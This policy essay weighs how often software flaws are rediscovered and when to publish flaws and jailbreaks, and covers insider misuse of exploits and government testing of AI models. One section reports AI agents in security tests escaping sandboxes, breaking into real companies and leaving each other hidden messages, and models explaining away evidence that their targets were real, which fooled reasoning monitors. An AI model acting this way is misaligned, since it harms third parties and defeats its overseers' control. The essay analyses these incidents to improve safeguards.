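A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about 18 months, well below the average. That implies a loss of roughly 17% a year in that period, three times the rate for the whole collection. The Intercept (2017) points out that software upgrades made some of these exploits obsolete, so not every loss was a rediscovery. Even so, the rediscovery rate may be well above 5.76% for newly found flaws, which are the ones an equities process has to decide about.

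Herr and colleagues instead used public data on 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it independently. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL's rate was only 3.5%, but its records were poor and didn't even show that two parties had found Heartbleed.

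The first version of the rediscovery study, published in July 2017, had higher figures. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% within a year, a range people still quote. Herr and Schneier's *What You See Is What You Get* (2017) acknowledged two mistakes within weeks. Some apparent rediscoveries in the Chrome data were duplicate reports of the same flaw, either by Google's automatic testing system or by one person. The October revision removed these.

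Even the corrected rate is more than double RAND's, and there are several likely reasons:

- BUSBY's exploits were of the kind governments buy, and their developers may have looked in places or used methods that other researchers did not. The flaws in the public data included many that were easier to find.
- Bug bounties draw many people to the same browsers and phones, which makes duplicate reports more likely.
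- RAND measured how often a secret flaw became public. Herr and colleagues measured how often two people reported a flaw to its maker, usually before a patch came out.
- RAND had usable dates for only about 127 exploits, so chance could have moved its figure considerably.

A government with a secret flaw most needs to know how often a hostile service finds the same flaw and also keeps quiet, and neither team measured this. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made this criticism of the RAND study, but it applies to both. Herr and colleagues think they probably undercounted rediscoveries, since few people bother to report a flaw once a patch is public and criminals rarely report at all. But some reports they treated as independent may not have been, because researchers watch where others are finding flaws and look there too.

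### Fifty secret flaws

For an agency or laboratory with 50 secret flaws, the table shows how many it should expect others to find in the first year, and how many would still be secret after three years if the rate stayed the same. The calculation uses each figure from Herr and colleagues as a yearly rate, which is approximate.

| Basis for the rate | Rate per year | Found by others in year one | Still secret after three years |
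|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, typical year | 5.76% | 2.9 | 42 |
| Herr and colleagues, corrected | 12.7% | 6.4 | 33 |
| Herr and colleagues, first version | 15–20% | 7.5–10 | 26–31 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android only | 21.9% | 11 | 24 |
| Assumed rate with AI | 50% | 25 | 6 |

Both sides of the debate can use RAND's figure. Any single flaw has a 94% chance of staying secret for the year, which sounds safe to an official deciding whether to keep it secret. But if the flaws are independent, the chance that others find at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.9424⁵⁰, or about 95%. Officials who consider flaws one at a time can have reasonable grounds for keeping each one secret, even though others are very likely to find at least one of them.

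The 50% in the last row is an assumption, but rates well above 12.7% existed before AI. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that duplicate reports reached 16.9% for its most severe class of flaws and 28.1% for the next.

### How AI could change the rate

People who use the same tool tend to find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered even when both parties found it with the same automatic testing program, reasoning that attackers can also use any widely available tool. This reasoning applies even more to AI models that millions of people can use.

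Attackers have started using AI. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) describes an exploit, apparently written with AI, for a zero-day in an open-source system. A mistaken assumption in the login code let an intruder get past two-factor authentication, and conventional security tools often miss this type of error. Google inferred the use of AI from overly helpful comments and an invented severity rating in the exploit's code. The attack failed, and Google told the software's maker about the flaw.

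AI doesn't necessarily make two searchers find the same flaws, though. Ablon and Bogart suggest that overlap may be low because software has so many flaws. If a program has 10,000 flaws and an attacker finds 100 of them at random each year, any particular flaw has a 1% chance of being found that year. If AI lets the attacker find 5,000 a year, the chance rises to 50%. But if AI also reveals that the program really has 500,000 flaws, the chance stays at 1%.

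When an AI system has a great many flaws, fixing one hardly slows an attacker, who can use another. Sharing findings widely therefore does the most good when developers can use them to fix flaws in bulk, since fixing thousands might slow the attacker down.

Even short delays could be harmful at the higher rates of rediscovery. In the data that Herr and colleagues studied, a second party reported 6.9% of Chrome flaws and 13.9% of Android flaws within a month of the first report. If the same rates applied to the 827 confirmed flaws that Anthropic had yet to report in May 2026, others would find between 57 and 115 of them within a month.

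### What attackers do with published flaws

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) is the best recent evidence on how often they exploit published flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

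That average includes thousands of minor flaws that no attacker would want. Google rated about 3% of the year's disclosures as high risk, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). That is roughly 1,800 flaws, and attackers exploited 75 flaws with that rating, or about 4%. A red-teamer's best findings probably belong in this high-risk group. Half of the flaws that Google attributed to AI let an intruder run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest.

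An AI agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let attackers run commands without logging in. One group was using the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven days. They stole data and installed malicious software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google considers such cases an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

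In a broader count, the security company VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws in the first half of 2026, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) adds that only 126 of more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing had entries in the standard public catalogue, and that attackers had used one of them. VulnCheck's rate is higher than Google's partly because VulnCheck counts more attacks. It listed nearly 500 exploited flaws in six months, while Google listed 141 in eight.

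Many attackers don't wait for publication. Google counted an average of 11 exploited zero-days a month in 2026, which would be about 88 of the 141 exploited flaws. Secrecy did not protect the victims of those attacks. But only 23% of the flaws on VulnCheck's longer list showed signs of attack on or before the day of publication.

Most of the growth since 2025 came from flaws that were already public. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to compare patches with older versions and to study published demonstration code. Wide sharing therefore does growing harm, especially when finders publish code that shows how to exploit the flaw.

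A rough calculation can compare the risk of publishing with the risk of secrecy. Suppose a finder publishes a serious flaw along with a patch. If attackers have a 4% chance of using the flaw, and 60% of users are still unpatched when they do, the expected share of users exposed is 2.4%. Now suppose the finder keeps the flaw secret for a year. If others have a 12.7% chance of finding it in that time, and one in five of those finders is an attacker, the chance of an attack is about 2.5%. Every user would be exposed because nobody has a patch, so the expected share is also about 2.5%.

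In this calculation, secrecy and publication carry almost equal risk, though secrecy would expose only 1.2% at RAND's rate and 10% at a rate of 50%. The 60% and the one in five are invented, so the result is only an illustration. It also understates the case for publication, because the risk of secrecy returns every year while the risk from publication shrinks as users install the patch. In addition, the 4% includes flaws that attackers were using before anyone published them.

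### How MLCommons decides what to publish

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds AI benchmarks, publishes some of its findings from jailbreak tests and withholds the rest. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

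They think decisions about release should take account of five things:

- severity, or how bad the harm could be;
- transferability, or whether the attack works on other models;
- scalability, or how easily an attacker could repeat it many times;
- patchability, or whether anyone can fix it;
- the possible consequences further on.

There is no formula for combining these. MLCommons treated every release as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. It also asked whether attackers lack information or something else, such as materials.

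MLCommons publishes each model's overall grade, the average result across all models for each type of harm, the scoring rules and the measured error rates. It withholds the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks.

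More severe hazards were not always kept more secret. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish more than averages across models, because a lack of specialised knowledge stops most attackers. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to abuse. MLCommons plans to publish those results once it can give margins of error.

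Another reason for secrecy applies to benchmarks but not to ordinary flaw reports. If the test prompts are public, a developer can train its model to refuse them and score better without making the model much safer. A published prompt can therefore become less useful even if its readers are honest.

Restricting access to the prompts and answers keeps outsiders from checking surprising results. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The automatic graders may also have made mistakes. Researchers could investigate if MLCommons gave them access, but that again leaves a small group to judge the evidence.

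### Which findings to share

Wide sharing works best for ordinary software flaws that have a patch. Users need to know why they should install the patch, and attackers can often work out the flaw from it anyway. But demonstration code saves attackers work and most users don't need it, so a finder can give it to the maker and to security companies immediately and publish it some weeks later.

If there is no patch, publishing immediately usually does more harm than good. The finder should still tell the maker at once, directly or through a clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle, because others may find the flaw while it waits in a queue. An early public warning is justified if attackers are already using the flaw, since secrecy then mostly keeps the victims ignorant, or if the maker ignores reports, since publicity may then be the only way to get a fix. The warning can name the feature users should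 turn off without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

When someone jailbreaks a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer needs the prompt, and so do competitors whose models have the same weakness. The public doesn't need the prompt, because users have nothing to install. Once the fix is in place, researchers benefit from knowing the general method, which helps them test other models.

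Whether to publish a jailbreak is harder to decide for open-weight models. Skilled attackers can remove these models' safeguards without a jailbreak, so keeping the prompt secret mainly stops unskilled users. The better reason to withhold the prompt is that it may also work on stronger closed models. A company choosing a model still needs to know how easily the model's safeguards fail, and it can learn this from a published grade.

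Evidence of dangerous capabilities should be split in the same way. The public should learn that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but publishing the transcript with the instructions could be disastrous, and no patch can make it harmless. The rediscovery studies don't justify releasing it on the grounds that others will find it anyway, because they measured how often people find the same bugs in software such as browsers and phones. Far fewer people can work out how to make a biological weapon, and a published transcript would most help those who can't.

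## How often testers' access and findings have been misused

Earlier calculations assumed that each person who holds a finding has a 0.5% or 1% chance of misusing it in a year. The known cases are too few to confirm those numbers, but they show which controls fail. Most of the cases come from ordinary computer security, and some involve people whose job was to build exploits or respond to attacks, so they are only partly comparable to AI red-teaming. No widely reported case involves an AI red-teamer who deliberately used a finding to attack someone.

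### Insiders who worked for the other side

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris that builds exploits for the US government and its allies. He stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, a judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison in February 2026. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* that in May the judge also ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, on top of $1.3 million he already owed. Prosecutors had sought $35 million.

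Trenchant kept its exploits on a network with no internet connection and had systems for detecting theft. These controls did little to stop Williams, who could see all the data, activity and logs on the network. Drawing on court papers, Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that the FBI warned Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, and that the company opened an inquiry and had Williams oversee it. Trenchant fired one of his subordinates, and Williams let the man take the blame. In June 2025 Williams agreed to sell another exploit for $500,000, and sent the buyer the code days before meeting FBI agents to discuss the thefts.

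Separation of duties inside Trenchant might have helped. The company could have required a second person to approve every copy that left the network, and the inquiry could have reported to L3Harris instead of to the manager of the unit under suspicion. Investigators should have treated anyone with Williams's access to the logs as a suspect from the start. Separating attackers from defenders would not have helped, because Trenchant only supplied attackers.

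Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years he was stealing from it. His contracts with the broker promised about $4 million, of which he collected roughly $1.3 million. His pay at Trenchant complicates the argument that researchers sell jailbreaks because nobody offers them a legitimate reward. Higher bounties may well keep some researchers honest, but they can't be relied on to exceed every buyer's offer.

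What the buyers did with the exploits is less certain. In the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, a prosecutor said the exploits were "likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims". Williams's lawyer replied that Williams had picked the products least likely to do harm, and that nobody had shown he knew they would reach a government. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, reported that Russian spies and Chinese criminals had used iPhone hacking tools that L3Harris probably built. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, thought Williams's sales seemed to explain how the tools got out, but called that part of the reporting speculation.

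The second case involves three men whose employers helped victims of ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Angelo Martino and Kevin Martin worked for DigitalMint, and Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia, according to The Hacker News' *Ransomware Negotiator Gets 70 Months in Prison for Aiding BlackCat Attacks* (2026).

Martino negotiated with the ransomware gang BlackCat on behalf of five clients while secretly taking money from the gang. He told the gang how much the clients' insurance would cover and what they planned to offer. Officials put the victims' losses at over $75 million (Holt, 2026, *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced*). DigitalMint has said it knew nothing of this and cooperated with investigators.

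The three men also carried out attacks in 2023. They rented BlackCat's ransomware for 20% of the takings, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. One victim paid about $1.2 million, which would have left each man with around $320,000. They also caused the leak of patient data from a doctor's office. Martin and Goldberg each got four years in prison. Martino got 70 months in July 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

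Clients relied mainly on DigitalMint's duty of confidentiality, which did not stop a negotiator who talked to the gang every day from leaking information. Separate roles could have limited what he leaked. One employee might have known the insurance limit and approved each offer, while another spoke to the gang without knowing the most the client could pay. The negotiator would still have learned a good deal from the offers.

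Rules about clients' files would not have prevented the men's own attacks, which used general skills and rented software. Goldberg worked for a different company from the other two and joined them anyway, which is a problem for any scheme that treats people in separate organisations as independent. Background checks might not have caught Martin either, because although the conspiracy had begun before DigitalMint hired him, he had no record of it for a check to find.

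### Stolen and leaked findings

The most damaging known loss of an exploit was the NSA's loss of EternalBlue, which used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. The next month, hackers whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean used it in WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry disrupted a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack that US officials believe cost about $10 billion.

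The NSA relied on secrecy to protect EternalBlue, and it has never said publicly how the Shadow Brokers got the exploit. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but many users had not installed it when WannaCry struck two months later. They would have had years to do so if the NSA had warned Microsoft earlier.

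Separate roles could have helped most in this case. A defensive agency that knew about the flaw and had no use for it would probably have told Microsoft long before the theft. But the NSA's own hackers had the exploit, and a separate agency would have heard about it only if the law required the hackers to share it.

Even an agency that guards an exploit perfectly can lose control of it by using it, because the target may copy it. In 2019, the security company Symantec found that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec suspected that the group had copied them from an NSA attack. This risk is lower for red-teamers, who normally use their exploits only against systems whose owners have agreed to the test.

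In 2020, Russian intelligence stole the red team's tools from FireEye, a security company that tested its customers' defences. The attackers got in through an update to SolarWinds, a network management program that thousands of organisations used. FireEye required staff to confirm logins with a second device, and it discovered the intrusion after the tools had been stolen, when someone registered an unfamiliar device to an employee's account. It announced the theft in December and published more than 300 detection rules so that anyone could spot the tools in use.

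Separating red-teamers from defenders would not have kept out the Russian hackers who stole FireEye's red-team tools. The damage was limited because the tools used no zero-days, only known flaws that customers could already patch, so publicity helped defenders more than attackers. FireEye said at the time that it had seen no sign of anyone using the stolen tools.

Some AI evaluators may soon hold collections of zero-days, which are serious, unpublished flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp, says a client wanted a harder security test in which models must exploit such flaws. To build it responsibly, he says, his firm would have to buy zero-days at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A theft from such a firm would be more like the leak of EternalBlue, the NSA exploit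 later used in the WannaCry attack, than the theft of FireEye's red-team tools, which contained no zero-days.

Leaks can also come from the people who are supposed to receive a finding. Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given security firms early details of flaws in Microsoft's products, so the firms can detect attacks when the patch comes out. Members must agree to keep the details confidential. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking that agreement.

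In July 2025 Chinese groups exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft had told members of its programme for giving security firms early notice of flaws about them on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. It saw the first attempted attacks on 7 July, the day before it released a patch. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details but has not publicly confirmed a leak. The timing is suspicious, but a researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May, so knowledge of the flaws may have spread another way.

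In August 2025 Microsoft stopped sending demonstration code to members of its Active Protections Program in countries that make companies report flaws to the state, including China. Those members now get a written description when the patch comes out. The confidentiality agreement was the weak control, since a firm can't honour it if the law requires the firm to tell its government. Formally separating defenders from attackers would not have helped, because the members were already defensive companies. Giving these members less information also leaves their customers less protected in the first hours after a patch.

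### The forum group that used Mythos Preview

A small group on a private online forum got around Project Glasswing's access rules on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and was still using the model when Bloomberg reported it two weeks later. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group found the model using information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI.

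The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which leave little doubt that it had access. Bloomberg's source said that the members had avoided security work, reportedly to escape Anthropic's notice, and that they could also reach other unreleased models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no sign that the activity went further. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, notes that it wasn't clear which vendor was involved.

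Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but unauthorized users got in through an account at a company that tests its models. Separating testers from attackers would not have prevented this, since nothing suggests that the contractor attacked anyone. Restricting the account to the contractor's own machines, one named person and one assigned test might have. These restrictions resemble the controls against credential theft in RUSI's framework. Closer monitoring might at least have shortened the two weeks of unauthorized access, although people who use a model for ordinary tasks are hard to detect.

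David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model. This case doesn't establish that, though a well-funded intelligence service could presumably do what a group of hobbyists did.

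### AI tests that broke into real companies

In 2026, AI agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acted as red-teamers in authorised security tests and entered the systems of real companies that had never agreed to be tested. No tester meant harm, but in each case the agent went from finding weaknesses to exploiting them.

OpenAI's agents caused the widest breach. The company had told them to exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden answer inside an environment that was supposed to be closed. In July they escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws, then broke into Hugging Face while looking for the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and an account at another service.

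The closed environment failed, and several other controls were not running. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it had not extended its monitoring of their reasoning to these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

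Staff also missed or misjudged earlier warnings. In late May, one team saw agents getting forbidden internet access. A security alert followed on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

The test itself encouraged the agents to go too far. It included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution. The agents had found a way to leave one another messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in those messages were among the 198. A human tester stuck on an impossible task would probably give up or ask for help, but these agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

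Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and it used stolen credentials to get into a security company. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

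Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It changed its mind in September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the transcripts more closely. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their targets were real. An internal research model stopped when it realised it had broken into a real company, but when Anthropic reran that test from various points, the model usually kept attacking.

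In a case similar to Anthropic's, a configuration error by Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet, where it exploited a flaw in another company's systems, a Meta spokesperson told Gold (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran, and Google confirmed this only in September (Willison, 2026).

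Irregular is a professional testing company independent of the developers, so these failures happened despite some organisational separation. That separation may have contributed, because Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood how the other had set up the test. Because three developers shared the contractor, weaknesses in its procedures could affect all of them.

In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test where the institute had deliberately given it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that in the earlier cases the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed before each test, check that every task has a solution and tell the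 model exactly which systems it may attack. A monitor must also be able to end the test while it is running.

Role separation would have helped if it had let someone outside the testing team stop a test. The people who want a test's results have a reason to let it continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Automated monitors can do some of this work, but they aren't fully independent of the models they watch. When Anthropic ran the old transcripts through new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

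### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Nobody knows what share of testers have misused their access or findings, because nobody knows how many did so or how many had either. Red-teamers don't need a licence, and no register lists them. Some are full-time employees, while others hunt for bounties part-time under a pseudonym.

The rate also depends on who counts as a red-teamer. Under a strict definition, none of the four convicted men was one. Williams managed a company that built exploits for spies, Martino negotiated ransoms, and the other two worked for firms that responded to attacks. Counting them would mean comparing them with everyone in similar security jobs, a far larger group than AI red-teamers. The Justice Department reports that its computer crime section has secured over 180 convictions since 2020, but that figure is little help because it doesn't separate security professionals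 from other offenders.

Many cases probably stay hidden. Williams first contacted the Russian broker in April 2022, and Trenchant did not learn that its code was missing until the FBI told it 30 months later. If a tester sells a jailbreak to one discreet customer, others might never find out. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach about its July report had not noticed that a model had broken in. The forum group's use of Mythos became public because somebody told a journalist.

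Organisations also choose what to look for and what to announce. Anthropic searched its old tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and found incidents from as far back as January. Meta and Google then confirmed their own cases. The clustering of announcements between July and September 2026 therefore reflects when companies looked more than when models misbehaved.

Outside testers have their own reasons to keep quiet. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators depend on developers for voluntary access and so "have to stay on their good side". A testing firm that reports a mistake by its own staff could lose its next contract. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter to Meta calling for federal disclosure requirements for tests of advanced models. These requirements would produce better figures on what models do in tests, but they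 might not cover a person who sells a finding.

Published lists of incidents can also mislead in the other direction, by counting one incident twice. The OECD's AI incident monitor seems to list the same Meta case in two entries. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes the event as harm to property. Anyone who counted entries would get two incidents, one harmful and one harmless. News coverage adds another bias, since it rarely mentions testers who report a flaw and do nothing more with it.

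Misuse by AI agents is easier to count than misuse by people, because developers keep transcripts of what agents do. In its first search, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six involved attacks on the same company in the same test, so the total is closer to three separate events.

The search also missed some transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Most of those transcripts did not come from security tests, so dividing the number of incidents by 481 million would make security testing look much safer than it is.

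### What a clean record can rule out

If a regulator followed 300 red-teamers for a year and learned of no misuse, the result would be compatible with any true annual rate from zero to about 1%. If each tester has a chance p of misusing access or findings in a year, and they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that chance is about 5%, and statisticians usually rule out a rate only when it would make the observed result less likely than that.

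The shortcut, called the rule of three, is to divide three by the number of people observed. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The rule assumes that every misuse is discovered. If only one in five is, the highest plausible rate is five times greater.

| Testers followed for a year with no known misuse | Highest plausible yearly rate if all misuse comes to light | If one case in five comes to light |
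|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |

These are upper limits, and the real rate could be far lower. But a 1% yearly rate would matter when many people hold the same finding, since 20 independent holders at that rate produce the 18% yearly risk in the first section's example. For evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need one year without misuse from 3,000 testers, or ten such years from 300.

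For very small groups, a clean record provides almost no information about the risk of misuse. Six METR employees have staff-like access at Anthropic. If none of them misused it for a year, the upper limit on the yearly rate of misuse would still be 39% per person, using the full formula because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few people. The limit is high because the group is small, which is no reason to distrust them. Anthropic has to judge the arrangement by its safeguards, because the record will be too short to help for a long time.

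One known case among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The limit would be less reliable if testers influence one another, as the three ransomware attackers did, because 300 people in a few close teams provide less evidence than 300 strangers. Testers who agree to let a regulator follow them are also probably more honest than those who refuse.

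## Whether a government can test AI models and also use them to attack

Figures on individual testers leave out official reuse of their findings, because testers who pass them to their own government's hackers may be following orders. Supporters of separate organisations and supporters of combined ones disagree most sharply about this risk. They have had a real case to argue over since June 2026, when the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, also became responsible for deciding which American AI models the government should examine before release.

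### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of how well a model can hack. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. Those officials have no vote, whereas other departments can outvote the NSA on the board that decides whether to keep software flaws secret.

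The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. The government's access can begin up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". The government could therefore have a model much earlier than 30 days before its public release, which is how news reports often describe the rule. If partners get a model 60 days before the public, the government could have it 90 days before.

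One clause protects developers from the testers by making access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", but it defines none of these. An insider-risk requirement could mean a background check, or it could bar testers from joining an attack team for a year. The most important term here is "use", which could limit agencies to testing the model, limit what they do with the findings, or only hold them to the developer's ordinary terms of service.

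The order therefore neither permits nor bars the offensive use of what testers learn. A zero-day that an NSA tester found with a covered model would still have to go through the equities process. But if the tester learned instead that the model is unusually good at attacking a certain make of factory controller, the equities process probably wouldn't apply, and only the undefined "use" requirements could keep that knowledge from the agency's hackers.

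The order creates no rights that anyone can claim in court, so developers would also struggle to use it to enforce any limits. A developer that thought an agency had misused its model would need a contract to rely on. The order directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the main federal hacking law doesn't prohibit lawfully authorised intelligence work.

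The order grants access to "the Federal Government" without naming an agency. A civilian body could run the tests and send the NSA's director only a score, which is all the director needs to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The wording would also allow the NSA's own hackers to run the tests.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the review window as time to probe models for offensive and defensive applications. "Offensive" need not mean that the United States plans to attack with them, since any red-teamer has to measure what an attacker could do with a model. But the administration wanted to use these models as well as test them. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, that directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff.

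### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework in early August, and the White House decided not to publish it. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cites three sources who said that only the participating companies would see the details. Those companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Axios expected the framework to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. That list does not include "use", though this may only reflect how the journalists summarised the order.

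The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the government released 132 pages of records after the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for them. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the policy only "very partly". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

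Developers are officially free to refuse to take part, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that they can't in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The think tank severely criticizes the administration but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

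This pressure matters because a developer's best protection against government reuse is the ability to set conditions. A company that fears losing a product launch may accept weak limits on what an agency does with its model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the labs probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

De Mooy accepts that testing before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay secret. She takes export control as her precedent, where for decades officials published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that triggered the rules but kept their assessment methods classified. Limits on the use of testers' findings would be even easier to publish, because an adversary would learn nothing about any model from a rule that findings may go only to people who can fix the problem.

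### The NSA's use of Mythos

Most of what the public knows about the NSA and Mythos comes from anonymous sources. In April 2026, two of them told Axios that the agency was using Mythos Preview. One said the NSA was among the organisations with access whose names Anthropic had not disclosed. At the time, the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and trying to cut the company off.

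By May the NSA was testing Anthropic's Mythos model on Microsoft's software. *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which unnamed officials said the model's speed had impressed the NSA. The officials did not say which flaws the model had found or whether the NSA already knew about them.

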